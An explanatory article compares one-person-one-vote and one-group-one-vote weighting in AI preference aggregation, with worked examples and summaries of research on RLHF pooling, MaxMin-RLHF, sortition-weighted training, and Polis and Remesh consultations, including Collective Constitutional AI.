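# One person one vote or one group one vote: how to weight people and groups when aggregating values for AI

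## What is the difference between counting persons and counting groups?

Aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one collective choice. Elections do this by voting, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same task. Millions of people may use one chatbot. The people whose judgments shape its behaviour disagree about politics, religion, medical advice and much else, so somebody has to decide how much each judgment counts.

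A person-level rule, or "one person one vote", gives every person the same weight. A group-level rule, or "one group one vote", sorts people into groups, such as countries, religions or age bands, summarises what each group wants, and then gives every group the same weight whatever its size. The United States Congress uses both, as seats in the House of Representatives follow population and every state has two senators. The rules differ in their unit of aggregation, which is what the final sum or average runs over, and they can produce different winners from the same preferences.

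### From choices to scores

Both rules average numbers, which in AI usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a reward score, a number for how good the answer is for a person. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

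The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The chance that y is chosen is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when y leads by one point. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change the predicted choices. Pairwise choices can therefore reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level. This will matter when we consider the worst-off.

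Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices at once, which weights people implicitly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose making this weighting explicit. Developers would train a model to predict how each individual would rate an answer, then feed the predicted ratings into a welfare function, a formula that turns individual ratings into one collective rating. The AI system would then learn to maximise the collective rating. The choice of formula determines whether persons or groups count equally.

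### The two formulas

A partition divides N people into G groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. Group g has n_g members. The reward score of option a for person i is r_i(a), where an option may be a single answer or a policy for how the system behaves.

Person-level rule: W(a) = (1/N) × Σ_i r_i(a)

Group-level rule: W(a) = (1/G) × Σ_g [ (1/n_g) × Σ_(i in g) r_i(a) ]

The person-level formula takes the mean over everybody. The group-level formula takes the mean inside each group, then the mean of those means. Multiplying its two fractions gives each member of group g a weight of 1/(G × n_g), compared with 1/N under the person-level rule. The group-level rule therefore gives people more weight when their group is smaller than the average group size, N/G, and less when it is larger.

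Imagine 1,000 people in groups of 900, 90 and 10, choosing between two options. The scores below are the averages within each group.

| Group size | Score for A | Score for B | Weight per member, person-level | Weight per member, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1/1,000 | 1/2,700 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/1,000 | 1/270 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1/1,000 | 1/30 |

Under the person-level rule, A scores (900 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.758 and B scores 0.601, so A wins. Under the group-level rule, A scores (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.467 and B scores 0.633, so B wins by a similar margin. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, but the group-level rule counts a member of the smallest group 90 times as much as a member of the largest, and it gives the two smaller groups, a tenth of the population, two thirds of the total weight.

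The group-level rule breaks a condition that voting theorists call anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues explain that if two voters swap their ballots before handing them in, the result should stay the same, which rules out giving some ballots more weight than others. Suppose a member of the group of 900 who gives A a score of 0.8 swaps ballots with a member of the group of 10 who gives it 0.2. The person-level score of A stays at 0.758, but the group-level score rises by about 0.02 because a rating in the smaller group carries 90 times the weight. Swaps within a group make no difference. Anonymity is a premise of May's theorem on majority voting, but whether it should bind AI developers is a moral question that the arithmetic can't settle. Conitzer and colleagues mention one possible reason for dropping it, which is that some raters may be more experienced than others.

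Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that randomise whole hospitals, schools or villages. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, give a made-up example in which a treatment improves the outcome by 5 points in two clusters of 10 people and by 1 point in two clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 points over individuals and 3 points over clusters. Both figures are correct, but the first is the benefit to the average patient and the second is the benefit in the average hospital. Their guidance asks researchers to state which one they want to estimate. A report on AI could just as easily give "average satisfaction" without saying whether the average is over people or groups.

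### A family of rules in between

The two rules are the ends of a range. The person-level mean can also be computed group by group, if each group's mean gets a weight equal to the group's share of the population. This works because the groups form a partition; Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that overlapping groups do not add back up to the population in this way. Now let the weight depend on size more or less strongly, through an exponent β:

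weight of group g = n_g^β / Σ_h n_h^β

where h runs over all the groups. At β = 1 weights are proportional to size, which is the person-level rule. At β = 0 every group has the same weight, which is the group-level rule. Within the groups, each member's weight is proportional to n_g^(β − 1).

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) sets out such a family for a process that used the language model GPT-4 and expert advice to turn the views of a sample of the US public into guidelines for AI assistants. At the midpoint, β = 1/2, which the paper calls "quadratically apportioned" agreement, a group four times as large gets twice the weight. In the example above, the square roots of the sizes are 30, 9.5 and 3.2, and A wins by 0.667 to 0.607, even though a member of the smallest group counts about 9.5 times as much as a member of the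 largest. B wins only when β falls below roughly 0.34, so a developer could give small groups a good deal of extra weight here and still reach the majority's choice.

In practice, weighting can be the last step of aggregation, so changing the weights doesn't change the earlier steps. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how people in 131 countries would answer survey questions. They averaged the predictions within demographic groups, then combined the groups in three ways: by population share, equally, and with more weight for smaller groups. Equal weights came closest to the real survey answers overall, but only by a small margin. For one model, the distance from the real answers was 0.267 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights.

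This result does not support one group one vote, because it concerns forecasting accuracy rather than how much say anybody ought to have. The target was the opinion of the whole population, and the predictions tended to be worse for the groups with the largest weights, so shrinking those weights reduced the error. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting "is not a universal fairness rule".

### When the two rules agree

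If all groups are the same size, the two formulas are identical. They can also agree when sizes differ a lot. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, give the condition for differences between averages: the individual and the cluster version come apart only if the difference in question varies with cluster size. For two options A and B, let d_g be the mean score of A minus the mean score of B in group g. Then

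(A's lead under the person-level rule) − (A's lead under the group-level rule) = Cov(n_g, d_g) / (N/G)

where Cov is the covariance across groups between size and lead. In the example the leads are 0.2, −0.2 and −0.5, so they fall as the groups get smaller. The right-hand side comes to 0.324, which is exactly the distance between a lead of 0.157 and a deficit of 0.167.

A group's general level of satisfaction therefore doesn't affect this comparison. A small group may be unhappy with every option, but if its members favour A over B by as much as everybody else does, both rules give A the same lead. Even when the leads differ, both rules can produce the same winner. If every group on average prefers the same option, that option wins for any β. The choice of unit changes the winner only when groups disagree about which option is better and the larger groups tend to be on one side and the smaller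 on the other. Many questions put to an AI system probably don't divide groups this way (nearly everyone wants correct arithmetic, for example), but contested moral and political questions often do.

### Whom to ask, what to count, and how much to favour the worst-off

It is easy to confuse the unit of aggregation with two other decisions, one of which is whom to ask. Developers can rarely question everyone a system affects, so they take a sample, and they may use quotas for age, sex or religion to make it resemble the population. A plain average over such a sample is still one person one vote, even though the quotas are set by group. In the example, a representative sample of 100 would contain 90, 9 and 1 people from the three groups, and the average over them estimates 0.758 for A and 0.601 for B.

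Developers can also make the reverse mistake. Suppose they recruit ten people from each group so that they hear enough from the small ones. If they average all thirty answers, they get about 0.467 for A and 0.633 for B, and have adopted the group-level rule without deciding to. If they instead weight each group's average by its population share, they get the person-level result, with much better information about the smallest group than a single respondent could give. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats data collection as a budget problem in which developers divide a limited number of comparisons among groups, with a minimum for each.

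The remaining decision is how averse to inequality the objective should be. The standard tool is the power mean, an average with an exponent p, which Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, write for n voters as

M_p(a) = ( (1/n) × Σ_i r_i(a)^p )^(1/p)

for positive scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. At p = 0 it becomes, as a limit, the geometric mean, which rewards scores that are both high and equal. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score in the list, which gives the max-min rule: pick the option whose worst-off person or group does best. The lower p is, the more the worst-off count.

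The scores in this formula can be those of persons or the averages of groups, so every value of p has a person-level and a group-level version. In the table below, we assume that everyone in a group has the same score.

| Exponent | Counting persons (A, B) | Counting groups (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (mean) | A wins: 0.758, 0.601 | B wins: 0.467, 0.633 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | A wins: 0.741, 0.601 | B wins: 0.400, 0.632 |
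| p → −∞ (max-min) | B wins: 0.2, 0.6 | B wins: 0.2, 0.6 |

A developer who counts persons gets B only if p is below about −3.1, while one who counts groups gets B even with no aversion to inequality. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) shows why the choice of weights is separate from the choice of p. In a weighted power mean, the value of a small improvement for a population is proportional to the population's weight times its current score raised to the power p − 1. The weight depends on whether the rule counts persons or groups, and the power term depends on how badly off the population is. Under option A with p = 0, if the rule counts persons, a small gain for a member of the smallest group counts four times as much as the same gain for a member of the largest, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. If the rule counts groups, the factor is 4 × 90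 = 360, because the largest group has 90 times as many members as the smallest.

In this example the smallest group is also the worst off under A, so both adjustments shift the result towards B. But small groups can also be privileged. Suppose A gives the group of 900 a score of 0.4 and each of the two small groups 0.9, while B gives everybody 0.5. The ordinary mean over persons picks B, by 0.5 to 0.45, and so does the max-min rule. The ordinary mean over groups picks A, by 0.733 to 0.5, which leaves nine tenths of the population worse off than under B. Equal group weights help small groups, so they help disadvantaged people only when those people are in small groups.

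The max-min row of the table doesn't show a further difference that arises because scores vary within real groups. Suppose one member of the group of 900 would score 0.1 under B, while the group still averages 0.6. A max-min rule over persons now selects A, whose lowest score is 0.2, but a max-min rule over groups still selects B because it compares only group averages.

Inequality aversion also requires more information. If a constant is added to all of one person's scores, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model still predicts the same choices for that person, and the same option still wins under either ordinary mean. But the added constant can change who is worst off, and therefore which option wins at any lower p. The ordinary means must assume that a one-point gap means the same for everyone. A max-min rule must also assume that the levels are comparable, which pairwise choices alone cannot establish.

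Actual projects mix these decisions. Konya and colleagues recruited participants in proportion to the US census, as one would for a person-level rule. But to find points of consensus, they ranked the participants' statements by the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group, a max-min rule that treats groups as if they were individuals. For the three finished sets of guidelines, they reported support of 75, 81 and 78% among all participants, and 70, 75 and 72% in the least supportive group.

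## How do current training methods weight persons and groups?

Ordinary RLHF gives equal weight to each comparison, not to each person or group. Developers pool the comparisons from all their raters and fit one reward model to them, so someone who makes 200 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who makes 20. A group's influence likewise depends on how many comparisons its members make. Several newer methods set these weights deliberately.

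### How pooling sets the weights

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard training loss, the quantity that developers make as small as possible when they fit the reward model:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

The sum runs over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The formula does not identify the rater. The method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true score. This is reasonable if they are judging, for example, whether a summary is accurate. But if raters want different things, fitting the reward model is effectively a vote among them.

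In that vote, a person's weight is their share of the comparisons. This matches the person-level rule only if the raters are a fair sample of the population and each supplies the same number of comparisons. It matches the group-level rule only if every group supplies the same total, divided evenly among its members.

Suppose everyone in the earlier groups of 900, 90 and 10 has their group's average scores. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a member of the largest group then picks A over B 55% of the time, a member of the middle group 45% and a member of the smallest 38%. If all 1,000 people make one comparison each, A wins 54% of them and gets the higher reward. If members of the middle group instead make 20 comparisons each and members of the smallest group 30, the three groups supply 30%, 60% and 10% of the data, although nobody chose those weights. A then wins only 47% of the comparisons,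 and B gets the higher reward.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues derive the same result for groups in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). The pooled preference is Σ_g η_g × p_g, where p_g is the probability that a member of group g prefers one answer to another and η_g is the group's share of the feedback. They also prove that the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those that would suit group g by at least ε(1 − η_g)/(4D), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D is a bound on the size of the model's features. If a group's share falls from a half to a tenth, this minimum difference rises by 80%.

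*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery. For each query, the lottery draws one of the people who labelled it, with probability proportional to the number of labels they supplied, and gives the answer that person picks. The proof assumes that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and that the queries in use resemble those in training. So even developers who have never thought about weights have set them "implicitly through who enters the labeling pool".

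When raters compare more than two answers, pooling their comparisons can favor an answer other than the largest bloc's first choice. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives. If 55% of raters rank A above B and B above C, while the other 45% rank B above C and C above A, then A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 72.5%, so B gets the highest reward because its broader acceptance outweighs A's narrow majority.

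Many developers undo this by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise contests they win. In the example, A now wins, and the 45% lose every contest that involves A.

### Experiments with pooled feedback

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how often a reward model predicts each group's choices as one group's share of the feedback shrinks. They had GPT-4 play raters in two groups with conflicting tastes, varied the ratio of the groups, and trained a single reward model on each mixture. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

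| Ratio of raters | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Mean of the two groups | Mean weighted by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than chance, and most of the drop in accuracy has already occurred at 2:1. Whether overall performance falls depends on whether groups or raters are weighted equally. The paper's "total" accuracy, which is the plain mean of the two groups, falls by 12 points. Accuracy for the average rater is the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who reported only that figure would miss the minority's decline.

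Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, attribute unfairness in RLHF to the averaging itself. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed, and technical, formal answers respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time. They made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts, and the researchers tested the reward models on raters kept out of training. A single pooled model agreed with those raters 46.9% of the time. Agreement ranged from 40.3% for one group to 56.2% for another, a gap of 15.9 percentage points.

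They then sorted raters into three clusters by which answers the raters had preferred, without using the true group labels, and trained a separate reward model on each cluster. Overall agreement rose to 67.9% and the gap narrowed to 9.6 points. The two groups that had done badly gained 27.6 and 32.8 points, while the group that had done best gained 7.3 points and ended up last.

The three groups were the same size and each rater judged a similar number of prompts, so the experiment can't show that larger groups outvote smaller ones, although the paper describes the result as a majority dominating two minorities. It does show that one score fits badly when some people want short answers and others want long ones. Separate reward models don't settle the weights either. Gopinadh and colleagues scored each group with its own model and never trained a language model. A developer who wants a single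 chatbot would still have to combine the three scores, by person or by group.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) collected 27,375 ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black raters, and repeated this with seven base models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

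Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback, and White raters' models scored 0.046 higher than Black raters' models. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences are roughly three to five percentage points. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and its ratings may match one group's view of emotional awareness more closely than another's, so a higher score doesn't prove that a group has better judgment. In the same answers, Black raters had seen more emotional awareness than White raters, and conservatives had seen more than liberals.

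The paper aims to find which group's preferences dominate after fine-tuning, but it shows only that it matters whose feedback a model learns from. Each model was trained on feedback from one group, so the paper doesn't test what happens when a single dataset combines feedback from different groups. The outcome would then also depend on how much feedback each group supplied.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues compared ways of pooling ratings when raters disagree. Each answer had about three raters, and they disagreed on 85% of the answers. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings cut it by 0.229, and taking the majority vote cut it by 0.158. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039. Averaging leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does, but it lets the outvoted rater affect the result, and it worked almost as well as keeping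 every rating. The extra training data from keeping every rating therefore can't be the main reason for the difference.

### Matching the raters to the population

Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) apply it to raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They use 57,750 comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographic details. The raters are 1,394 people in several countries, but the target population is US adults. The paper therefore sets quotas for seven attributes (ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age), so that each category's share of a 145-person panel is within 10% of its share of the target population.

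Many different panels can meet such quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN builds a lottery over them that makes the smallest chance of selection any rater has as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This protects people's chances of being heard and is separate from how well they fare under the finished model. The lottery gives each rater i a probability π_i of sitting on the panel. A developer can draw one panel and train only on its members' comparisons, which the paper calls Hard Panel, or keep everybody's comparisons and use π_i as a weight, which it calls Soft Panel:

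loss = (1 / Σ_i π_i) × Σ_i π_i × (mean loss over rater i's comparisons)

Taking the mean for each rater, which the paper calls "one person, one voice", removes the advantage of prolific raters. The Soft Panel loss equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

Although the quotas refer to groups, this correction gives each person in the population equal weight. Suppose a pool contains 60, 30 and 10 raters from the groups of 900, 90 and 10 people. To restore the population shares, a developer must count a rater from the largest group five times as much as one from the middle group and 15 times as much as one from the smallest. A small group therefore loses influence if it was over-represented in the pool.

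To test the result, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles for AI behaviour from an earlier consultation of about 1,000 US adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the competing models' answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Soft Panel beat training on the unweighted pool in 52.0% of comparisons, and Hard Panel beat it in 61.8%. Hard Panel also won 57.6% of comparisons against a model trained on 230 raters labelled in PRISM as representative of the US.

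The 52.0% is the better measure of reweighting's effect, which is small, because both models learned from the same comparisons. Hard Panel's objective is the same as Soft Panel's on average over the lottery, so its larger lead needs another explanation. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so Hard Panel went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times. When they shortened its training, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, as only 56 of its 145 members took part from the US.

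### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF was an early attempt, in 2024, to stop pooled training from overriding small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues grouped raters by how they chose and not by who they were. Their algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats this until the assignments settle. It then trains one language model with the objective

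maximise over π: min_g F_g(π) − penalty

where π is the language model's policy, F_g(π) is the average reward that group g's reward model gives to its answers, and the penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned starting model. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model in that group's favour. Group size has no place in the formula, unlike in population-proportional methods, which tie a group's influence to its numbers. Ten people get all the weight while they are the worst-off group, and lose it as soon as another group falls below them.

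In a first experiment with the small model GPT-2, 80% of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were positive and short. A second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing three pairs of groups. After pooled training on a 10:1 mixture, the minority groups preferred the trained model to its starting version only 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0% of the time. After MaxMin training, the figures were 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6%, and the majorities did no worse than under pooling.

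That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The MaxMin models were trained on an even split of raters, so pooled training on a 1:1 mixture is a fairer baseline. The gains over that baseline for the same three groups were about 8, 2 and 3 points on 50 test prompts. The algorithm also has to compare reward levels across groups to find the worst-off one, and pairwise choices don't reveal those levels.

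A welfare floor is a less drastic form of protection, and it can apply to persons as well as groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the weighted sum of everyone's welfare on condition that nobody falls below a set level. They prove that this gives the same solution as ordinary maximisation with weights w_n + η_n, where w_n is person n's starting weight and η_n is zero unless that person would otherwise fall below the floor. A developer could start from one person one vote and add weight only where the floor requires it. In data from 2,387 raters of language-model answers, pooled RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. The floors prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and did so more as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of this reduction.

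### Deciding whom to ask

Weights can also enter before training, when developers decide whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, from October 2026, considers a developer who has an AI model's guesses about how each person would choose between pairs of answers and can afford to replace only some of the guesses with real human choices. A person's utility U_i is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person's preferences. The developer maximises

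J = Σ_i w_i × (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ

where w_i is the person's weight, ε is a fixed constant, and ρ does the work of the exponent p in a power mean, so that a lower ρ favours people whom the labels represent badly. The method, which the paper calls welfare-aware preference acquisition, repeatedly asks the question with the largest expected gain in J. That gain is roughly proportional to three factors multiplied together:

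(expected error removed) × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ − 1)

A question is worth more if the AI's guess is probably wrong, if the person belongs to a group the developer wants to favour, or if the person's other labels are poor. Each utility belongs to a person, so setting all the w_i equal gives each person the same weight in deciding how to spend the budget.

The researchers simulated the process with personas from several regions, using a dataset that already contained the personas' true choices and a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. For the African personas, average utility was 85.5% when questions were chosen at random and 90.4% under the welfare-aware method with equal weights and ρ = 1. The researchers then doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas and set ρ to −5. Utility for this tenth rose from 90.4% to 94.4%, while the average for all the personas fell by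 0.1 points and utility for the worst-served tenth fell by 0.4 points.

Doubling a group's weight does not necessarily double the attention it receives. When the favoured tenth had double weight and ρ was 1, it received more than a third of all the questions. A lower ρ reduced this share, because each question to a person whom the labels already represent well then adds less to J.

Models trained on the mixture of real and guessed labels achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of real labels would have brought. The choice of welfare weights made very little difference at this stage. In two regions and across four settings of the weights, the trained models' scores differed by at most 0.13 points, while the method beat random questioning by at least 0.37 points. The training loss may be part of the reason, because it includes the same number of comparisons for every persona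 and counts each equally. Members of the favoured group therefore have more accurate labels but no extra weight in training.

### Comparing weights on the same forecasts

Wu and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of population and equal weights, although their method, Demographic Pluralism (September 2026), forecasts opinion and trains nothing on preferences. For each survey question and country, it forms groups by combining age and gender with whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant. It estimates a group's population share w_g by multiplying the national shares of its attributes, for example the share of men aged 15 to 64, the share of graduates and the share of Christians. There are about 32 groups in an average case. Each group's forecast averages several viewpoints, to allow for variation within the group, and the forecasts then receive one of three sets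 of weights:

- Population weights: w_g
- Equal weights: 1/G
- Inverse weights: (1 − w_g) / (G − 1)

The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the forecast and the real national answers over 28,763 country-question cases. The distance is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Language model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
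| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights beat population weights by 0.0015 to 0.008, which is small next to the gains from the rest of the method. For comparison, an earlier approach, Modular Pluralism, scored 0.3366 with Phi-3.5. On a subset of 1,676 cases about health and the environment, equal weights beat population weights with three models and practically tied with them on the fourth. Inverse weights did almost as well as equal weights because the two are nearly identical. With 32 groups, a group with 10% of the population gets an inverse weight of 2.9% and a group with 1% gets 3.2%, while equal weighting gives both 3.1%.

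If every group's forecast and population share were exact, population weights would reproduce the national answers. Equal weights can therefore come closer only because some forecasts or shares are wrong. One problem is that the forecasts were less accurate for larger groups. In poorer countries, the average error was 0.1295 for the third of groups with the largest weights and 0.1138 for the third with the smallest.

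This explains only part of the result. The rank correlation between a group's weight and its error was just 0.059 in those countries and about zero (−0.006) in rich ones. The researchers also measured each group's error against the national answers rather than the group's own, so a group that differs from the rest of the country can show a large error even if its own answers were forecast correctly. The population shares are rough too, because multiplying the shares for each attribute assumes, for instance, that education is unrelated to age.

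The finding is about accuracy, not fairness, so a pollster could use equal weights and still believe that every citizen should have the same say.

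## How do public consultations on AI count groups?

A developer can also ask people directly which rules an AI system should follow. Participants usually write short statements and vote on one another's, and the organisers then need a way to pick the winners. Two well-known platforms, Polis and Remesh, use bridging, which ranks statements by how much approval they win from people who otherwise disagree. Both use each group's approval rate and ignore the group's size. The consultations that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since 2025 mostly count individuals.

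### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source website where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and can add their own. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), describe how the software sorts voters into groups. Nobody votes on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis, which compresses many columns of data into a few, to place voters on a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm called k-means divides the map into opinion groups, with each voter in exactly one. The groups depend on how people voted, not on their age, religion or country.

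The non-profit behind Polis explains the scoring in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*; research papers call the same score group-aware consensus. For a statement s,

score(s) = Π_g (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

where A_g is the number of people in group g who agree with the statement, V_g is the number who vote on it, and Π means that the groups' results are multiplied together. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set this estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and they pull it towards one half when few people have. Three unanimous supporters give 0.8, and thirty give 0.97.

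Apart from this smoothing, a group's size does not affect its approval rate. If a group doubles in size and its members vote in the same proportions, A_g and V_g both double and the rate stays the same. Polis therefore uses a group-level rule. The product of the groups' approval rates ranks statements in the same order as their geometric mean, which is the power mean at p = 0 with every group counted once.

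Suppose the groups of 900, 90 and 10 from the earlier example were opinion groups on Polis. A statement that everybody supports except the group of ten has 99% approval overall but scores 0.08. A statement with 70% approval in every group scores 0.32 and ranks well above the first. The Computational Democracy Project intends the score to let "even a single small group united in opposition" keep a statement from ranking high.

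### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, used Polis to write a constitution for a language model. A constitution here is a list of principles, such as "choose the response that is most respectful", that developers use in training to decide which of two answers is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk answers.

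The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic entries, which left 275 statements. Participants cast about 38 votes each on average, so the software filled in most of the votes behind the opinion map.

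Polis found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper contains no explanation.) When both groups approved of a statement at the same rate, one more supporter in the smaller group raised the statement's score about 1.8 times as much as one in the larger group.

Huang and colleagues then took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% approval in each group, or with 72.3% in one group and unanimous approval in the other. If everybody had voted on a statement, 107 members of the smaller group, only a tenth of all participants, could have kept it out by not agreeing.

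Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Others failed because the groups disagreed, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as starting statements. They had also supplied statements about free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities, none of which is among the final principles.

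The paper doesn't compare the group-level score with a ranking by overall approval, so it is unclear how often the score changed the outcome. The two rules can give different results. For example, a statement with 95% approval in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has 86% approval overall but scores 0.67 and fails, while a statement with 86% approval in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. But participants agreed about most statements (the median gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points), so the two rules probably chose many of the same principles.

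The resulting list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's version. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, about half the concepts and values overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. It also answered some factual questions that the company's model avoided, such as whether the moon landing was faked. Human raters found the company's model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning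 about 53% of comparisons.

On questions from political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every ideological group. The researchers think this is because it more often gave no opinion. A model trained on principles that the public chose can therefore represent public opinion less accurately if people also want it to stay neutral.

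These differences show the effect of replacing a company's principles with the public's, but not the effect of counting groups. Measuring that would have required another model trained on the statements with the highest overall approval.

### The Remesh rule

Organisers who use the consultation platform Remesh usually choose the groups in advance. Remesh then ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which is the max-min rule. Participants vote on only some of the statements, and an algorithm predicts their other votes.

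In US consultations in 2023, Konya and colleagues asked 273 people how an AI should handle questions about vaccines when medical opinion is divided. One participant suggested giving people all the available information and referring them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Another wanted the AI to say that there is a debate and set out the arguments. Both ideas had 55% support overall, but the second ranks higher on support across groups. It had at least 51% support in every group by age, religion and sex, while only 46% of people under 34 agreed with the first.

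In 2024 the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, used Remesh in a setting where treating groups equally mattered much more. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a series of dialogues among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. The organisers used three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They feared that dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians would marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either group.

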